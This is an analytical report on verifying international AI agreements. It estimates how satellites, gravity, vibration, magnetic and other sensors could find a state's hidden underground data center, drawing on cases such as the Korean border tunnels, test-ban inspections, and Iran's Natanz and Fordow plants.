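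Analysts studying Punggye-ri also watched the tunnel entrances. 38 North's *High Resolution Satellite Imagery Shows Continued Tunnel Construction at Punggye-ri* (2015) describes images with 30-centimeter pixels that show a canopy over one entrance and mining-cart rails crossing a bridge to the spoil heap. The analysts inferred from the rails that digging was continuing. 38 North (2017) tracked the growth of another heap by comparing its edge with a small shack that stayed in the same place. That heap measured about 100 by 40 meters, and the heap from the reference site could cover more than seventeen times that area.

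The method works on much smaller projects than a data center for 100,000 H100-equivalents. By the same arithmetic, a 1.5 MW site for 1,000 H100s would leave about 7,000 cubic meters of spoil, more than three times the heap that 38 North measured in December 2013. The small amount of waste rock at Yongdok-tong, a North Korean weapons site, led CSIS, a Washington think tank, to judge that a tunnel there was probably for storage or explosives testing. A trail running about 100 meters up the hill suggested where the tunnel's air vent might be.

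But analysts already knew these were weapons sites and looked at them repeatedly. Someone searching a whole country for an unknown tunnel would find quarries, road cuts and ordinary mines, all with heaps of fresh rock beside them.

A state can also disperse the spoil by using it in construction. In 2022, North Korea resurfaced the roads at Punggye-ri with some of its spoil, and 38 North (2022) expected this to make later estimates of tunnel length less precise. Resurfacing roads would be impractical for the reference site, whose 700,000 cubic meters of spoil would cover nearly 400 kilometers of road 6 meters wide to a depth of 30 centimeters. But a large dam or highway embankment could absorb that much. A verifier who suspected this could compare the amount of rock the project needed with the output of its declared quarries.

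### Roads, housing and concrete

Concrete deliveries could add to the spoil traffic. Lining the halls and tunnels with 30 centimeters of concrete would take about 60,000 cubic meters, or 7,500 loads in mixer trucks that hold 8 cubic meters each. A remote site using that much would probably have its own concrete plant, recognizable by its silos, conveyors and heaps of sand and gravel. In strong rock, workers might instead spray on a coat a few centimeters thick, using a small fraction of the concrete.

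The workers also need somewhere to live. Gizmodo describes the "man camps" now going up for data center construction in remote parts of the United States, a practice that came from the oil industry. Rows of temporary cabins in an empty valley would be easy to see, but a site near a city might not need them because builders could commute.

Excavation, spoil and construction traffic don't show what a tunnel is for. A satellite imagery company spotted what looked like a new tunnel and new roads at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, but its analyst told NPR that their purpose was far from clear (*A New Tunnel Is Spotted At A Chinese Nuclear Test Site*, 2021). The purpose of a tunnel in an ordinary mountain will be even harder to determine. A data center does need unusually large electrical and cooling connections, but workers may not install them until late in the project.

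### Ground movement seen by radar

Digging can make the ground above sink slightly, and radar satellites can measure this. A satellite passes over the same place twice and compares the timing of the radar waves that bounce back. The radar on Europe's Sentinel-1 satellites has a wavelength of about 5.6 centimeters. If the ground moves 2.8 centimeters away from the satellite, the round trip gets longer by one full wavelength, and software can detect a small fraction of that shift. Radar also works at night and through clouds.

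Radar images show large areas of sinking ground well. Fatholahi, He and colleagues (2021), in *Monitoring surface deformation over oilfield using MT-InSAR and production well data*, measured sinking of up to 13.5 millimeters a year over an Iranian oilfield. Perkins reports that radar images showed an area 2 kilometers long at the Nevada Test Site had sunk about 8 centimeters in just over a year.

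A tunnel moves the ground much less. Engineers estimate the deepest point of the dip above it like this:

maximum sinking = ground loss × cross-section ÷ (2.5 × K × depth)

Ground loss is the volume of earth that squeezes into the tunnel, as a share of the tunnel's volume, and K describes how widely the dip in the ground spreads. *Optimal monitoring location for risk tracking of geotechnical systems* (2022) works through an example in soil, with a tunnel 12 meters across and 23 meters deep, a ground loss of 0.5% and a K of 0.5. With these values and a cross-section of 113 square meters, the ground sinks by about 20 millimeters, which is enough for radar to measure in good conditions.

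At a depth of 100 meters, the same formula gives a dip of about 4.5 millimeters. Hard rock squeezes into a tunnel far less than soil does, and if the ground loss were a tenth as large, the dip would be under half a millimeter. The dips from several halls side by side would add up, but the total might still be only a millimeter or two, spread over a wide area. Rain, frost and growing plants would easily mask it.

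A US government research project found the same limits. In *Indirect Measurement of Underground Facility Expansion/Extent*, Champion, Dahlke and colleagues tried to estimate a tunnel's size from a map of how the ground above it had sunk. The method worked on simulated data, but it did worse for deeper or narrower tunnels. Adding data from other kinds of sensors helped.

Radar may be more useful for finding the spoil than the tunnel. Freshly dumped rock scatters radar waves differently from the surface it covers, so a growing heap stands out when analysts compare two passes, even if clouds have hidden it from ordinary cameras for months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that intelligence agencies already use geophysical sensors to detect underground construction, and suggests using these sensors to deter secret data centers. Analysts can also use instruments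 to look for finished chambers, but these are generally harder to find.

### Using a hole that already exists

A state can avoid most of the excavation, spoil and construction traffic by moving into an existing mine, rail tunnel or bunker. Commercial operators usually do this, and Miller (2026) finds in *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* that most underground data centers occupy existing spaces. Pionen, 30 meters below Stockholm, began as a civil defense bunker in 1943. Iron Mountain's site in Boyers, Pennsylvania, was a working limestone mine until the early 1950s.

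Norway's Lefdal mine, with 80 MW already in use, comes close to showing that an old cavity can hold the reference site. A state with a similar mine might need to dig only a few connecting passages.

It would still have to equip the site. A hundred thousand H100s fill 12,500 servers, which together weigh about 1,600 tonnes and would need fewer than 200 truckloads. The electrical and cooling equipment is bulkier. The first phase of Intacture, a site planned at 5 MW, needed 54 kilometers of cable and 3 kilometers of pipe. A reasonable guess is that equipping the reference site would take a few thousand truckloads in total, perhaps a tenth of the traffic needed to dig it from scratch. A busy factory might receive that many deliveries in a year. The most distinctive loads would be the main transformers, which can weigh over 100 tonnes each and need special trailers.

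Many old cavities are the wrong shape for a data center. A double-track rail tunnel about 9 meters wide would have to be over 3 kilometers long to provide 30,000 square meters. Teague and colleagues note that copper cables between racks reach about 3 meters and the usual short-range optical cables reach about 50, so computers spread along a tunnel would need longer-range, more expensive links. If dense racks reduced the space needed to 5,000 square meters, about 550 meters of tunnel would be enough, which is more practical.

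It is also a big help to the verifier that people usually know about old mines and tunnels. Mining records, railway maps and military archives list many of the large ones. An agreement could require each state to declare every cavity above a certain size, and inspectors could then look for new power lines, guards or water pipes at supposedly abandoned sites. The Boyers site has a single entrance road, which makes it easy to guard and to watch. Working mines are harder to check, because trucks and power lines are normal there and mining can keep creating new space.

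### When a buried site is most exposed

Experts often argue that a hidden site is easiest to detect while the state is building it. Teague and colleagues conclude this about seabed sites, for which they find satellite images most useful during construction and maintenance. It is probably also true of a tunnel that a state digs from scratch in hard rock. The spoil from the reference site would cover about 700 pixels in a free Sentinel-2 image, while the finished site might show only a few doors in a hillside, especially if its waste heat goes into deep water.

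The claim is weaker for other buried sites. Construction in an old mine may look like renovation, and the power supply and waste heat, which last as long as the site runs, would give a verifier more evidence than construction would. The same could be true of a newly dug site that releases hot air through large vents. A state that digs inside a working mine can also attribute almost everything satellites see to mining until the electrical equipment arrives.

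A state could dig its halls before it signs an agreement, when nobody has a right to ask what they are for, and install the chips later. But satellites routinely photograph the ground, and Sentinel-2's archive goes back to 2015. A verifier who becomes suspicious of a hillside because of its power line can use old images to find the months when the spoil heap was growing and estimate how much space is underground.

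## Instruments for finding underground facilities

Photographs of spoil, roads and power lines can lead a verifier to a hillside, but they don't show what is inside it. Several instruments can sense a cavity through rock or detect the machines running in it. Nearly all have to be within about a kilometer of the site, and some within 100 meters.

*Characterization of Underground Facilities* (Happer, Cornwall et al., 1999) is old but still useful because it reviews almost every method. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, wrote it for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Most of the ranges below follow from its figures.

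| Method | What it senses | Approximate range | Where the instrument works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravimeter | Missing weight of rock | 50 m or more for a large tunnel | On the ground, standing still |
| Gravity gradiometer | How fast gravity changes with height | About 100 m | On the ground, perhaps in low aircraft |
| Geophone | Vibration from machines or digging | Up to about 1 km | On the ground |
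| Active seismic survey | Echoes from a cavity | About 100 m | On the ground |
| Ground-penetrating radar | Radio echoes from buried objects | Meters to a few tens of meters | On the ground |
| Conductivity survey | A gap in rock that conducts electricity | About three tunnel diameters | On the ground |
| Magnetic sensor | Currents in machinery and cables | About 1 km for machinery | On the ground or in low aircraft |
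| Muon detector | Cosmic-ray particles that crossed less rock | Hundreds of meters, very slowly | Below or beside the cavity |
| Satellite radar | Sinking of the surface | Tens of meters deep, in soil | In orbit |

### Searching a country and checking a hillside

Koopmanschap and Barten call this kind of sensing "a confirmation tool, not a search tool". They cite *MASINT* (2022), a primer from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. MASINT, or measurement and signature intelligence, identifies things by physical traces such as vibration, heat or magnetism. The primer lists vibrations, magnetic and electric fields, and disturbances in gravity among the traces that could reveal an underground construction project. It doesn't distinguish searching from confirming, which is Koopmanschap and Barten's interpretation.

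A vibration sensor with a range of 500 meters covers about 0.8 square kilometers. Covering a country of a million square kilometers would take about 1.3 million sensors, all on the territory of a state that may object to them. A verifier who already suspects one valley of 10 square kilometers would need about 13.

### Weighing the missing rock

Rock is much heavier than air, so gravity is slightly weaker directly above a tunnel. For a long, straight, horizontal tunnel, the reduction is:

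reduction in gravity = 2πGρR² ÷ z

G is the gravitational constant, ρ is the density of the rock, R is the tunnel's radius and z is the depth of its center. For a tunnel with a radius of 5 meters at a depth of 50 meters, in rock that weighs 2,600 kg per cubic meter, this gives:

2π × 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 2,600 × 5² ÷ 50 ≈ 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ meters per second squared

Geophysicists measure such small differences in microgal (1 microgal is 10⁻⁸ meters per second squared). The tunnel lowers gravity by about 54 microgal, or one part in 18 million.

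A good gravimeter on the ground can measure that. Happer and colleagues put the resolution of a stationary instrument at about 10 microgal, or perhaps 1 with great care. In a moving car or aircraft, they put it at about 1,000 microgal, which is far too coarse to detect such a signal.

A satellite could not detect a tunnel by its gravity. At a height of 500 kilometers, the formula gives a signal of 0.005 microgal even for an infinitely long tunnel, and a real one would produce far less. Gravity satellites map features about a hundred kilometers across.

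Measuring a signal of 54 microgal is easier than identifying its cause. Gravity falls by about 3 microgal for every centimeter the instrument is raised, so an error of 18 centimeters in the surveyed height could hide the tunnel's signal or produce a false one. Nearby hills and buildings also pull on the instrument, and a buried streambed can produce the same dip as a tunnel. *Mobile and remote inertial sensing with atom interferometers* (2013) explains that surveyors looking for a structure usually start by estimating its shape, depth and density, so they know how large a signal to expect. Someone searching unknown ground has no such estimate.

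The reference site would be a much bigger target than one tunnel. If its 480,000 cubic meters of excavation were all on one level and spread over 12 hectares, with pillars of rock between the halls, the missing rock would be equivalent to a layer 4 meters thick. Gravity above the middle would be lower by about 240 microgal if the halls were 100 meters down, 70 microgal at 300 meters and 30 microgal at 500 meters. A careful survey might detect all of these differences on flat ground. But errors in correcting for the terrain could easily exceed the two smaller figures under a steep mountain, where a deep site is most likely to be.

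### Quantum gravity sensors

A gravity gradiometer measures gravity at two heights and takes the difference. Vibration and tilt affect both readings almost equally, so subtracting one from the other removes most of their effect. The gradient is measured in eötvös (E), where 1 E is a change of 0.1 microgal per meter of height. Above the example tunnel, the gradient changes by about 11 E.

Quantum versions use two clouds of very cold atoms, one above the other. Laser pulses split and recombine the atoms as they fall, which shows how strongly gravity pulls on each cloud. Physicists have built such instruments since the 1990s but were slow to get them out of the laboratory. Veryaskin and Tobar (2021) wrote in *Can Traditional Terrestrial Applications of Gravity Gradiometry Rely Upon Quantum Technologies?* that research in the area had lost much of its momentum a few years earlier.

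The next year, *Quantum sensing for gravity cartography* (Stray, Lamb and colleagues, 2022) reported the first outdoor detection of a tunnel with one of these instruments. The University of Birmingham team took readings every half meter along an 8.5-meter line on a road between two tall buildings, above a utility tunnel 2 meters wide and 2 meters high. They located the tunnel's center to within about 20 centimeters horizontally and estimated its depth at 1.9 meters, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 4.2 meters. *Quantum gravity detector provides mapping breakthrough*, an announcement by the British research funding agency UKRI, says the instrument was developed partly under a contract for the Ministry of Defence.

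This was a real advance, but it has limited bearing on finding a bunker. The team knew where the tunnel was, and used building plans and ground-penetrating radar to predict its signal of about 150 E. Their instrument had an uncertainty of 20 E after ten minutes, nearly twice the 11 E signal from the example tunnel. If the noise kept averaging out, measuring that signal clearly would take about five hours at each point. An ordinary gravimeter would do better, because a tunnel's effect on gravity weakens in proportion to depth, while its effect on the gradient weakens with the square of depth.

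By 2025 the instruments fitted in a van. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of subsurface structures with a vehicle-based atom gravity gradiometer*, surveyed a small wood behind their institute in Wuhan, where they had noticed an underground entrance and suspected a civil defense tunnel. The gradient dipped twice along a 16-meter line. When the building's managers let the team in, they found a basement room next to a water reservoir, both less than a meter below the surface. An ordinary gravimeter had detected an anomaly of about 150 microgal there but had not clearly separated the two structures. The team also used the gradient to estimate that the water was 1.81 meters deep, and a direct measurement gave 1.85 meters.

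The Wuhan instrument is about six times as sensitive in the laboratory as Birmingham's was outdoors, and could in principle measure the example tunnel in under ten minutes. But in the wood, repeat readings differed by an average of 15 E, which is more than the tunnel's signal. A light wind rocked the van enough to interrupt the work, and leveling took up to five minutes at some points.

Stray and colleagues expected practical instruments to become 10 to 100 times more sensitive within five to ten years, or between 2027 and 2032. If a tenfold gain held up in the field, the example tunnel would be easy to measure, but someone would still have to drive a van over it.

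Aircraft might eventually remove that requirement. Happer and colleagues reported that older, non-quantum gradiometers on ships and aircraft could already detect about 1 E. In theory, that is enough to find a tunnel up to 29 times its radius away, so a plane 100 meters up could detect a tunnel with a 5-meter radius buried 45 meters deep. They still rated the method's prospects as uncertain. A plane flying that low would also need the host's permission.

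### Vibration

Geophones are small, cheap sensors that measure how fast the ground is moving. Three or more can locate a machine by comparing when its vibrations reach each of them. Lower-frequency vibrations travel farther. Happer and colleagues put the range at 20 to 60 meters in soil and 200 to 600 meters in rock for the highest useful frequencies, around 250 hertz.

Their figures also allow a rough estimate for a data center. If one watt of vibration enters the rock, the ground 100 meters away moves at about 2.5 micrometers per second, ignoring absorption. A geophone's own noise is about 0.003 micrometers per second in a band one hertz wide. At 1 kilometer, with moderate absorption, a steady 100-hertz hum would still be about three times as strong as that noise. At 3 kilometers, it would be too weak to detect even after a day of averaging.

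Any estimate of the vibration a data center puts into the ground is a guess. Pumping 3.6 cubic meters of seawater per second through the reference site might take about a megawatt, and if a millionth of that power went into shaking the rock, the rock would receive one watt. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the operator could dampen the machinery's vibration.

Digging is much louder. In one test, a geophone at the surface clearly picked up a 1 MW tunnel-boring machine working 50 meters down, and the signal stopped when the machine did. A US research call, ORISE's *Detection and Characterization of Tunnels and Underground Facilities*, asked for ways to detect construction automatically.

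Lasers can measure vibration from a distance by bouncing light off a surface and timing tiny changes in the reflection. According to Happer and colleagues, a contractor used one to detect the boring machine and to measure the vibration of an exhaust stack above underground generators. The contractor thought drones or even satellites could do this for some targets. The JASON scientists were more cautious about bare ground, where air turbulence made the laser 30 to 1,000 times as noisy as a geophone. Vents, stacks and exposed pipes are better targets because they shake more.

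An active seismic survey makes its own waves with explosives or a vibrating truck, so the host would notice it. The recorded echoes can show the depth and outline of a cavity. But at the most useful frequencies the waves are 20 to 50 meters long in rock, so the survey might detect a group of large halls but would miss a single narrow tunnel.

### Radio, magnetism, muons and radar

Ground-penetrating radar sends short radio waves into the soil and records their reflections. It shows fine detail, but only near the surface, because wet soil and clay absorb the waves quickly. A verifier using it would be more likely to find a buried cable, pipe or sealed entrance than the data halls.

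Longer radio waves go deeper and drive weak currents through the ground, which an empty tunnel interrupts. Experience in mining and oil exploration suggests that surveyors can detect a tunnel down to about three times its diameter, or 30 meters for the example tunnel. Happer and colleagues describe a company that hoped to double or triple this depth with better software. In Alaska, the company located a mine tunnel 2.5 meters wide and 25 meters down in very uniform rock. Its results were mixed in Texas, where the tunnel was 5 meters wide and 55 to 60 meters down, near a boundary between chalk and shale. Groundwater confuses the method, and a host could easily block it. The sensors in these tests were 4 meters apart, and surveying a square kilometer at that spacing takes over 60,000 measurements.

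Magnetic sensors may be the most useful instruments for finding a data center, because they respond to the electricity it uses. Motors and transformers produce magnetic fields that alternate at the frequency of the grid. These fields weaken with the cube of distance, but Happer and colleagues thought a sensor might detect machinery from about a kilometer away if natural magnetic noise didn't drown out the signal.

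Power lines are easier to detect because they are long. DARPA's advisers heard about airborne sensors that could detect some power lines from up to 40 kilometers away, and lines as deep as 100 meters underground. The sensors measure only the part of the current that doesn't cancel between the wires, so a well-balanced cable would be harder to find. Still, a plane or van with such equipment could reasonably look for a buried power supply like Iraq's at Tarmiya. Once inspectors find the line, they can attach a small device to record how much current it carries.

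Muons are particles that cosmic rays create in the atmosphere. They pass through rock but gradually lose energy, so more of them get through where there is a cavity. In the 1960s, the physicist Luis Alvarez used them to search the Second Pyramid at Giza for hidden chambers and found none. Happer and colleagues dismissed muons as completely impractical for finding underground facilities. Physicists later used them to find a large void in the Great Pyramid, in 2017, but the objection still mostly holds. Muons come from above, so the detector has to be lower than the cavity or off to one side. For a bunker, that usually means drilling a deep hole next to it and then collecting data for weeks or months.

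Satellite radar can be used without the host's permission, but it is poorly suited to deep tunnels in hard rock. It can detect shallow tunnels in soil even after the digging, because the ground above them can keep sinking. The ground above one British tunnel, 13 meters down in clay, had sunk 2.2 centimeters after 23 days and 8 centimeters after 504. Radar might also find entrances. A pulse that travels down an open tunnel and back arrives late and leaves a smear in the image, which software could turn into a bright spot. Happer and colleagues tested this idea only in a simulation.

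### How searchers found the Korean border tunnels

In the early 1970s, North Korea began digging tunnels under the demilitarized zone, the strip about 250 kilometers long that separates it from South Korea. The search for them is the longest public test of these methods. Hundreds of South Korean and American personnel found four tunnels in the 16 years to 1990.

- **The first, 1974.** According to the U.S. Army, a South Korean patrol saw steam rising from the ground and heard explosions underneath.
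- **The second, 1975.** Intelligence reports pointed to an area near Cholwon. A South Korean firm drilled 69 holes there and found nothing. American military engineers then drilled around the clock for twelve days and hit a void 47 meters down.
- **The third, 1978.** A defector had described a tunnel near Panmunjom, but searchers couldn't pin it down until something burst out of an old borehole. The Army attributes this to a faulty dynamite charge. Southeast Missourian's *Underground movement* reports that the South Koreans had filled their boreholes with water, which gushed out when the diggers set off a blast. The National Interest's *North Korea's Most Lethal Weapon Isn't Nuclear Weapons (It's Underground Tunnels)* also describes a jet of water.
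- **The fourth, 1989.** This one was 145 meters down in the eastern mountains. Lavin and Rogers, in *North Korean Infiltration Tunnels and Clandestine Tunnel #4*, describe geologists mapping the granite and its faults while geophysicists used seismographs to search at depths of 30 to 150 meters. Drillers then confirmed the tunnel.

Instruments clearly mattered most in finding the fourth tunnel. Happer and colleagues concluded that defectors were the most important source overall, followed by North Korean mistakes and luck. They also concluded that drilling and geophysics mainly helped to locate exactly a tunnel that someone had already reported. Defectors also said that North Korea had completed about a dozen tunnels by the 1970s, so the searchers may have missed most of them. The North Koreans sometimes held artillery practice nearby to cover the sound of blasting.

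The searchers also had false alarms. A cable to London from the British defense attaché's office in Seoul, signed Bates, reported on a suspected tunnel where six boreholes had hit cavities. The South Koreans dug a tunnel to reach the cavities and found that they were natural.

This record is discouraging, since the searchers could drill anywhere on the southern side and knew roughly which strip of land to search. But the tunnels were very small. Korean War Educator, a history website, says the second tunnel was 2 meters wide and 2 meters high. It would have lowered gravity by less than 3 microgal at a depth of 50 meters, and the fourth tunnel would have lowered it by about 1 microgal. The reference site would produce a much larger signal, 240 microgal at 100 meters. It also needs a large power supply and cooling system, while an infiltration tunnel can sit empty and silent for years.

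### The inspection kit of the test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty already provides for using these instruments on another state's land. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) classes the treaty's on-site inspections as challenge inspections, which one state can request when it suspects another of a violation. These inspections can't happen until the treaty enters into force, and its Executive Council would then have to approve each request.

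The inspectors would start with the least intrusive methods. CTBTO's *On-site inspection techniques*, from the organization preparing to carry out the treaty, sets out the order:

1. For up to 25 days, inspectors look around, photograph the area, measure radiation, take samples and make one flight of up to 12 hours. They also set out about 40 groups of four seismometers to record the small tremors that follow an underground explosion.
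2. If the findings justify it, they map gravity, magnetism and electrical conductivity in the most suspicious places. They can use ground-penetrating radar and active seismic surveys, and look for cavities that resonate when seismic waves pass through them.
3. With the Executive Council's approval, they drill.

*Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the organization was due to rehearse this in Namibia from October 10 to November 20, 2026, with about 250 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment. *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (Hartman, 2026) gives the search area as about 900 square kilometers, with planted sites for the teams to find. A country of a million square kilometers contains over 1,100 areas of that size, so even the most developed system of ground inspection needs someone else to narrow down the location first.

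Much of this equipment would suit an AI agreement, and underground data centers would often be easier to find than the cavities left by nuclear tests. The test-ban organization estimates that a one-kiloton explosion 200 meters down could leave a cavity about 17 meters across. If empty, that cavity would lower gravity at the surface by only about 1 microgal, while the reference site at the same depth, with the layout assumed above, would lower it by about 120. The science of finding the smaller cavities is still developing. *Insight into the modeling of seismic waves for detection of underground cavities* (Esterhazy, Schneider and colleagues, 2017) checks simulations against an exact mathematical solution, to help give test-ban inspections a rigorous scientific basis.

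Some of the equipment would need to change. Radiation measurements would be useless unless the site had its own reactor. Forty groups of seismometers spread evenly over 900 square kilometers would be nearly 5 kilometers apart, which may be close enough to detect tremors but is too far to detect pumps reliably. Inspectors looking for a data center would do better to begin with a magnetic survey for power lines and then put their seismometers around the places where the lines end. They would have more time than test-ban inspectors, who have to hurry because tremors from an explosion die away. A data center produces vibration and heat for as long as it runs.

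### Telling a data center from another occupied tunnel

Finding a cavity doesn't establish what it is used for. Like data centers, command bunkers, ammunition stores, pumping stations and enrichment plants have lights, fans and people inside. A verifier would have to look for a combination of signals that few of these other facilities produce.

**Steady hum.** Transformers vibrate at twice the grid frequency, or 100 hertz in China and 120 in the United States. Pumps and fans add other tones. A data center produces these vibrations at nearly the same strength day and night, whereas a working mine's vary with blasting, crushing and shift changes. The hum alone is weak evidence of a data center, since any large bunker has transformers and pumps. It is useful when combined with the size of the power supply. A command bunker might use a few megawatts, so a 150-megawatt supply would be hard to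 explain.

**Constant heat.** Inspectors could compare the electricity entering a site through its power line with the heat leaving in its exhaust or cooling water. At a data center, the two should nearly match. A match would rule out an aluminum smelter, which stores part of its energy in the metal, but not an enrichment plant. If the site releases hot air, inspectors might see it from outside the fence, because warm air bends light and makes the background shimmer. Happer and colleagues calculated that an observer 3 kilometers away could easily detect the shimmer with a lens 6 centimeters across, given a distant enough background. The shimmer is much harder to see from above because the ground is directly behind the vent.

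**Fiber links.** Almost any modern facility has a fiber-optic cable, and the glass carries no current that a magnetic sensor could detect. Champion and colleagues, who also mapped how the surface sinks, tried to estimate the size of underground facilities from traceroutes, which record the machines a message passes through on its way across the internet. This can help only if some of the site's equipment is connected to the internet, and a single training cluster doesn't have to be. Several hidden sites training one model together would need links between them, so an unusually large fiber connection to a supposed ammunition store would be worth asking about.

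**Swings in power.** A training run's power draw may look steady over a day but jump from one second to the next, because thousands of chips finish a step and wait for each other at the same time. Meta reported sudden changes of tens of megawatts in power use across the data center where it trained Llama 3. Smelters and enrichment plants normally draw power much more steadily. A current sensor on the power line could record such swings without anyone entering the site, although batteries between the line and the chips would smooth them out.

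Of these signals, only the swings in power use suggest AI training rather than another steady use of electricity. A bank's servers or a bitcoin mine could produce the same hum, heat and average load. But the swings would be absent if the chips were running finished models for many separate users.

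## What Natanz and Fordow show about buried programs

Most ground instruments become useful only after someone suspects a particular site. Two underground plants in Iran, at Natanz and Fordow, are the best-documented examples of how a site comes under suspicion. Iran built both to enrich uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235, the form that splits most easily. Reactor fuel usually contains 3 to 5% uranium-235, and bombs about 90%. Iran enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas in thousands of centrifuges, tall cylinders connected in groups called cascades.

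### Natanz, made public in 2002

Around 2000 or 2001, workers began digging huge open pits at Natanz, in central Iran. They built concrete halls in the pits and buried them under earth, so satellites could photograph the layout before the halls were covered. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear site there. The group thought it was a fuel factory. American intelligence was reportedly already watching the site, but it is not publicly known when that began. That December the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, published satellite images and concluded that Natanz was probably a centrifuge plant. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, first visited in February 2003.

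Iran could argue that keeping Natanz secret broke no rule. At the time it had to declare a nuclear plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material, and Natanz had none yet. In 2003 Iran accepted a stricter rule that required design information as soon as it decided to build. An AI agreement that made states declare a data center only when the chips arrive would repeat the older rule's mistake of letting states build in secret.

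### Fordow, made public in 2009

Iran built its second plant inside a mountain near Qom. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009), commercial satellite images indicated construction there between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006. Iran told the agency about the plant only in a letter dated September 21, 2009. Four days later the United States, Britain and France revealed it, as Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* recounts. American officials said they had known about it for several years, and they believed Iran wrote the letter because it had learned that the plant was no longer secret.

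Inspectors visited Fordow in late October. They found pipes, cables and mounting pads for about 3,000 centrifuges, but no centrifuges. What they saw matched the extensive design details that several governments had already given the IAEA. Satellites can't photograph the inside of a mountain, so somebody had presumably obtained plans or talked to people who had seen them.

Satellite images alone would probably not have exposed Fordow. In *Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date*, Brannan dated the start of work on the enrichment plant to between January 2006 and June 2007. Images from 2004 and 2005 already showed tunnel entrances, but Brannan thought they belonged to an ordinary military tunnel that Iran later converted. "The Iranian military has hundreds of these around Iran," Brannan said in Global Issues' *New Doubt Cast on U.S. Claim Qom Plant is Illicit*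 (2009). Iran similarly told the IAEA that Fordow was one of several shelters it had prepared in case of attack, and that its atomic energy organization had received the site in the second half of 2007.

Both accounts now look doubtful. In 2018 Israel seized a large archive of Iranian nuclear documents, including a photograph of the enrichment plant's support facilities. FDD (2019), a Washington think tank that favors a hard line on Iran, dates the photograph to 2004 or earlier. It concludes that Iran began the plant as early as 2002 and meant it to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one or two bombs a year. If this is right, outsiders spent nine years inspecting and debating a known site without learning its original purpose. Old satellite images can't show when a state decided how to use a tunnel.

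Exposure didn't stop either plant. Natanz had 8,692 centrifuges installed by November 2009, and Fordow began enriching uranium in late 2011. A 2015 agreement halted enrichment at Fordow, but Iran resumed it in 2019, after the United States left the agreement.

### An enrichment hall and the reference site

Fordow needed very little electricity. An early Iranian centrifuge might draw about 100 watts, including its share of the pumps and cooling:

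3,000 × 100 = 300,000 watts, or 0.3 MW

The 150 MW reference site draws 500 times as much power as Fordow would at 100 watts per centrifuge. The 100 watts is a rough assumption, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it, because for Fordow to reach 150 MW, each centrifuge would have to draw 50,000 watts, about as much as 50 American homes. The Los Angeles Times (2009) reported that Natanz had a capacity of more than 50,000 centrifuges, but even that many would have needed only about 5 MW at 100 watts each.

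| | Fordow, as planned in 2009 | Reference site |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area of the halls | Perhaps 3,000 to 6,000 m² | 30,000 m², or about 5,000 m² with very dense racks |
| Machines | About 3,000 centrifuges | 100,000 H100s in 12,500 servers |
| Electricity per machine | About 100 W | About 1,500 W, including cooling |
| Total electricity | 0.3 MW | 150 MW |
| Waste heat | 0.3 MW | 150 MW |
| Water to remove the heat, warmed by 10 K | 7 liters per second | 3,600 liters per second |
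| Supply chain | Centrifuges made in Iran, with some imported materials | Chips from a handful of foreign factories, for most states |
| Staff | Perhaps dozens | Perhaps 100 or more |
| Time to a useful result, once running | About a year for one bomb's worth of uranium | Under six hours for 10²⁴ FLOP, almost eight months for 10²⁷ |
| Traces in the environment | Uranium particles | Heat and vibration while running, but no residue |

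The staffing figures are guesses, and Fordow's floor area assumes one to two square meters per centrifuge.

Fordow's electricity would run about 200 H100s, almost enough to break the strictest of the proposed agreements. Its transformers and water chillers fitted in one utilities building, and its heat could have left through an opening of less than 2 square meters. Fordow is therefore a good precedent only for a very small violation. The reference site is much closer in power to Iraq's plant at Tarmiya, which had a 175 MW substation.

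The low power use also made it easier to convert a spare tunnel. Almost any military shelter has or can get a few hundred kilowatts for lights and fans. A state that put the reference site in a similar shelter would still have to bring in a high-voltage supply and find somewhere to release 150 MW of heat.

Supply chains also help the verifier of an AI agreement, because few states can make their own AI chips. Iran can make its own centrifuges, and it told inspectors that some of Fordow's equipment came from Natanz. But it still depended partly on foreign suppliers, and Western agencies learned a lot by tracking its purchases, especially those made through the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan.

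Uranium leaves lasting evidence that computing doesn't. IAEA inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths and analyze the particles. At Natanz the particles were enriched to at most 4.4%, which supported Iran's statement that it was staying below 5%. Iran had secretly tested centrifuges in one workshop, and in 2003 it renovated the workshop before inspectors could take samples. They still found enriched uranium there. A data center's owner can erase its drives, and a chip that trained a banned model looks the same as one that forecast the weather. Inspectors who arrive late might learn how much computing a site had, but not what the owner used it for.

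Natanz and Fordow both became public before they had enriched any uranium, so uranium particles didn't reveal them. The lack of residue from computing therefore probably makes little difference to whether a verifier finds a site, though it does make a violation harder to prove afterwards.

### What the 2025 strikes showed about depth

Israel began bombing Iran on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined on June 22. Fordow was reportedly at least 80 meters underground. The largest American bunker-busting bomb, the 30,000-pound GBU-57, can reportedly penetrate about 60 meters. If those figures are right, the rock above Fordow should have protected its centrifuges.

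American bombers aimed at the ventilation shafts, which let the blast reach the centrifuge hall. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) reports that they dropped twelve GBU-57s, some into the craters of earlier ones to carry the blast deeper. Iran had covered the shafts with concrete pads, which evidently failed to protect them. Bermudez infers from the precision of the attack that the United States and Israel had extensive intelligence about the facility, possibly including blueprints.

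Two more GBU-57s hit Natanz, where the halls were much shallower. In *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso overlaid a construction-period image on one taken after the attack and found that the bombs had probably gone straight into an enrichment hall. The old images could still be used to locate the halls more than twenty years after workers covered them.

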